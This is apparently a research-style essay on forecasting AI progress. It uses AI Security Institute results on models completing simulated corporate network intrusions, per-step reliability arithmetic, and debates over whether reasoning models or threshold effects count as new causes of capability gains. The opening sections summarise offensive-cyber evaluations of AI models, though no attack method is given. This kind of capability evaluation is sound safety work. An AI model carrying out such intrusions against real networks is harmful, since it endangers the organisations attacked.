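The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can break into simulated company networks. An attack on one network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps.

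The many-step formula fits this fairly well. If all the steps were equally hard, finishing 30 percent of the time would require about 96.3 percent reliability per step, and the average attempt would get through about 18 steps. The actual average of 22 suggests the later steps were harder. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded twice as often, which would require only 98.4 percent reliability per step. With ten attempts each, luck could also explain the difference.

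The institute's hardest network is more difficult to explain this way. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken through and that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the two newer models extra access at the start. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 95 percent would require errors per step to fall nearly 60-fold, regardless of the number of steps. If there were only a few runs, the true chances might have been 20 and 80 percent, but errors per step would still have had to fall about sevenfold.

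Other tests show a smaller improvement between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. By the same formula, errors fell by a factor of only about two and a half. The comparison is rough because the average covers different scenarios, but it suggests that the older model had been stuck on a few particular steps of the hardest network, or that the newer models were much better at recovering from mistakes. Logs showing where GPT-5.6 Sol stopped would help decide between these explanations. If it always stopped at the same place, solving that one problem could have turned failure in every run into success in every run.

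Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. Anyone following this measure would have expected AI to beat harder networks soon, but probably could not have predicted which model would beat the hardest one.

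### Were reasoning models a new cause?

Measured progress sped up around the time companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Whether this was a new kind of cause depends on how finely people divide causes. If the causes of progress are compute, data and better algorithms, reasoning models added no new cause. But if learning to predict human text is separate from learning by trying problems and getting rewarded for correct answers, the second cause had hardly contributed to language models before and suddenly became important.

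Described in even finer detail, reasoning models look old again, because they combine earlier methods with large language models. DeepMind had trained AlphaZero by reinforcement learning years before. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting, in which people get a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This helped only once models had about 100 billion parameters. Reasoning models therefore look a lot like a configurational cause, a new arrangement of familiar ingredients.

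If the level of description isn't fixed, either side can win this argument by choosing one that suits it. A more useful test is whether relations fitted to data from before the change still predict results after it.

For example, suppose that among older models, ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a score, and ten times as much thinking time adds 4. A new model has ten times the training compute and thinks for a hundred times as long, so we would expect it to gain 18 points. If it gains about 18, companies have used more of the same two causes. If it gains 30, something else is contributing. A forecaster who had looked only at training compute would have predicted 10 points and suspected a new cause in both cases.

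The public evidence isn't good enough to run this test properly. Epoch AI found that a line fitted to older models predicted newer ones poorly, but its trends relate scores to dates, not inputs. Outsiders mostly don't know how much compute each company used for reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that results on particular tasks are much harder to predict from compute than a model's error at predicting text is. A new model would have to exceed what the old relations predict by more than this usual scatter.

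The same paper cites research in which further training after the main run often brings out abilities a model already had. That fits a comparison by Sinha and colleagues, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3, answering without writing out its working, couldn't complete even four steps of the running-total task at once. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could complete more than 100. V3 evidently had much of the knowledge it needed but couldn't use it over a long sequence.

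Reasoning models therefore seem better described as a new combination of familiar causes. Even so, a forecaster in 2023 who correctly expected only familiar causes and extended the existing trend would have underestimated the progress that followed.

### A new cause or a crossed threshold

High-temperature superconductors are an example of an old relation failing. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. A theory from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or −243 °C. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted above 90 kelvin. More accurate measurements of the older materials would not have helped anyone predict this. By contrast, the aeroplanes that crossed the Atlantic were about as fast as earlier progress in aeroplanes implied.

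A method may fail at a task only because it hasn't been scaled up past some threshold, so its failure is strong evidence that a new cause is needed only if somebody has tried using a lot more of it. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame and proposed training a different kind. Google later built PaLM, which had the same basic design but was about three times as large, and it clearly beat chance.

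*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the scoring rule, test questions or prompt are changed, and whether the model works differently inside afterwards. The first three checks help to rule out false jumps. The last is less useful for the takeoff debate, because Baherwani and colleagues found new mechanisms appearing inside models during ordinary training, when the progress came just from more training.

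The best evidence for a new cause would be a method that beat the old one on many unrelated tasks with equal compute, data and thinking time, and by far more than algorithms usually improve in a year. The old method's partial scores on those tasks should also have shown no sign that it was about to succeed. Byrnes expects a brain-like design to need about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which could be a clear case, depending on when it appeared. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability a thousandfold in a little over six years. A system that matched the best models of late 2026 with a thousandth of their compute would therefore be strong evidence of a new cause if it appeared in 2027, but roughly on trend if it appeared in 2033.
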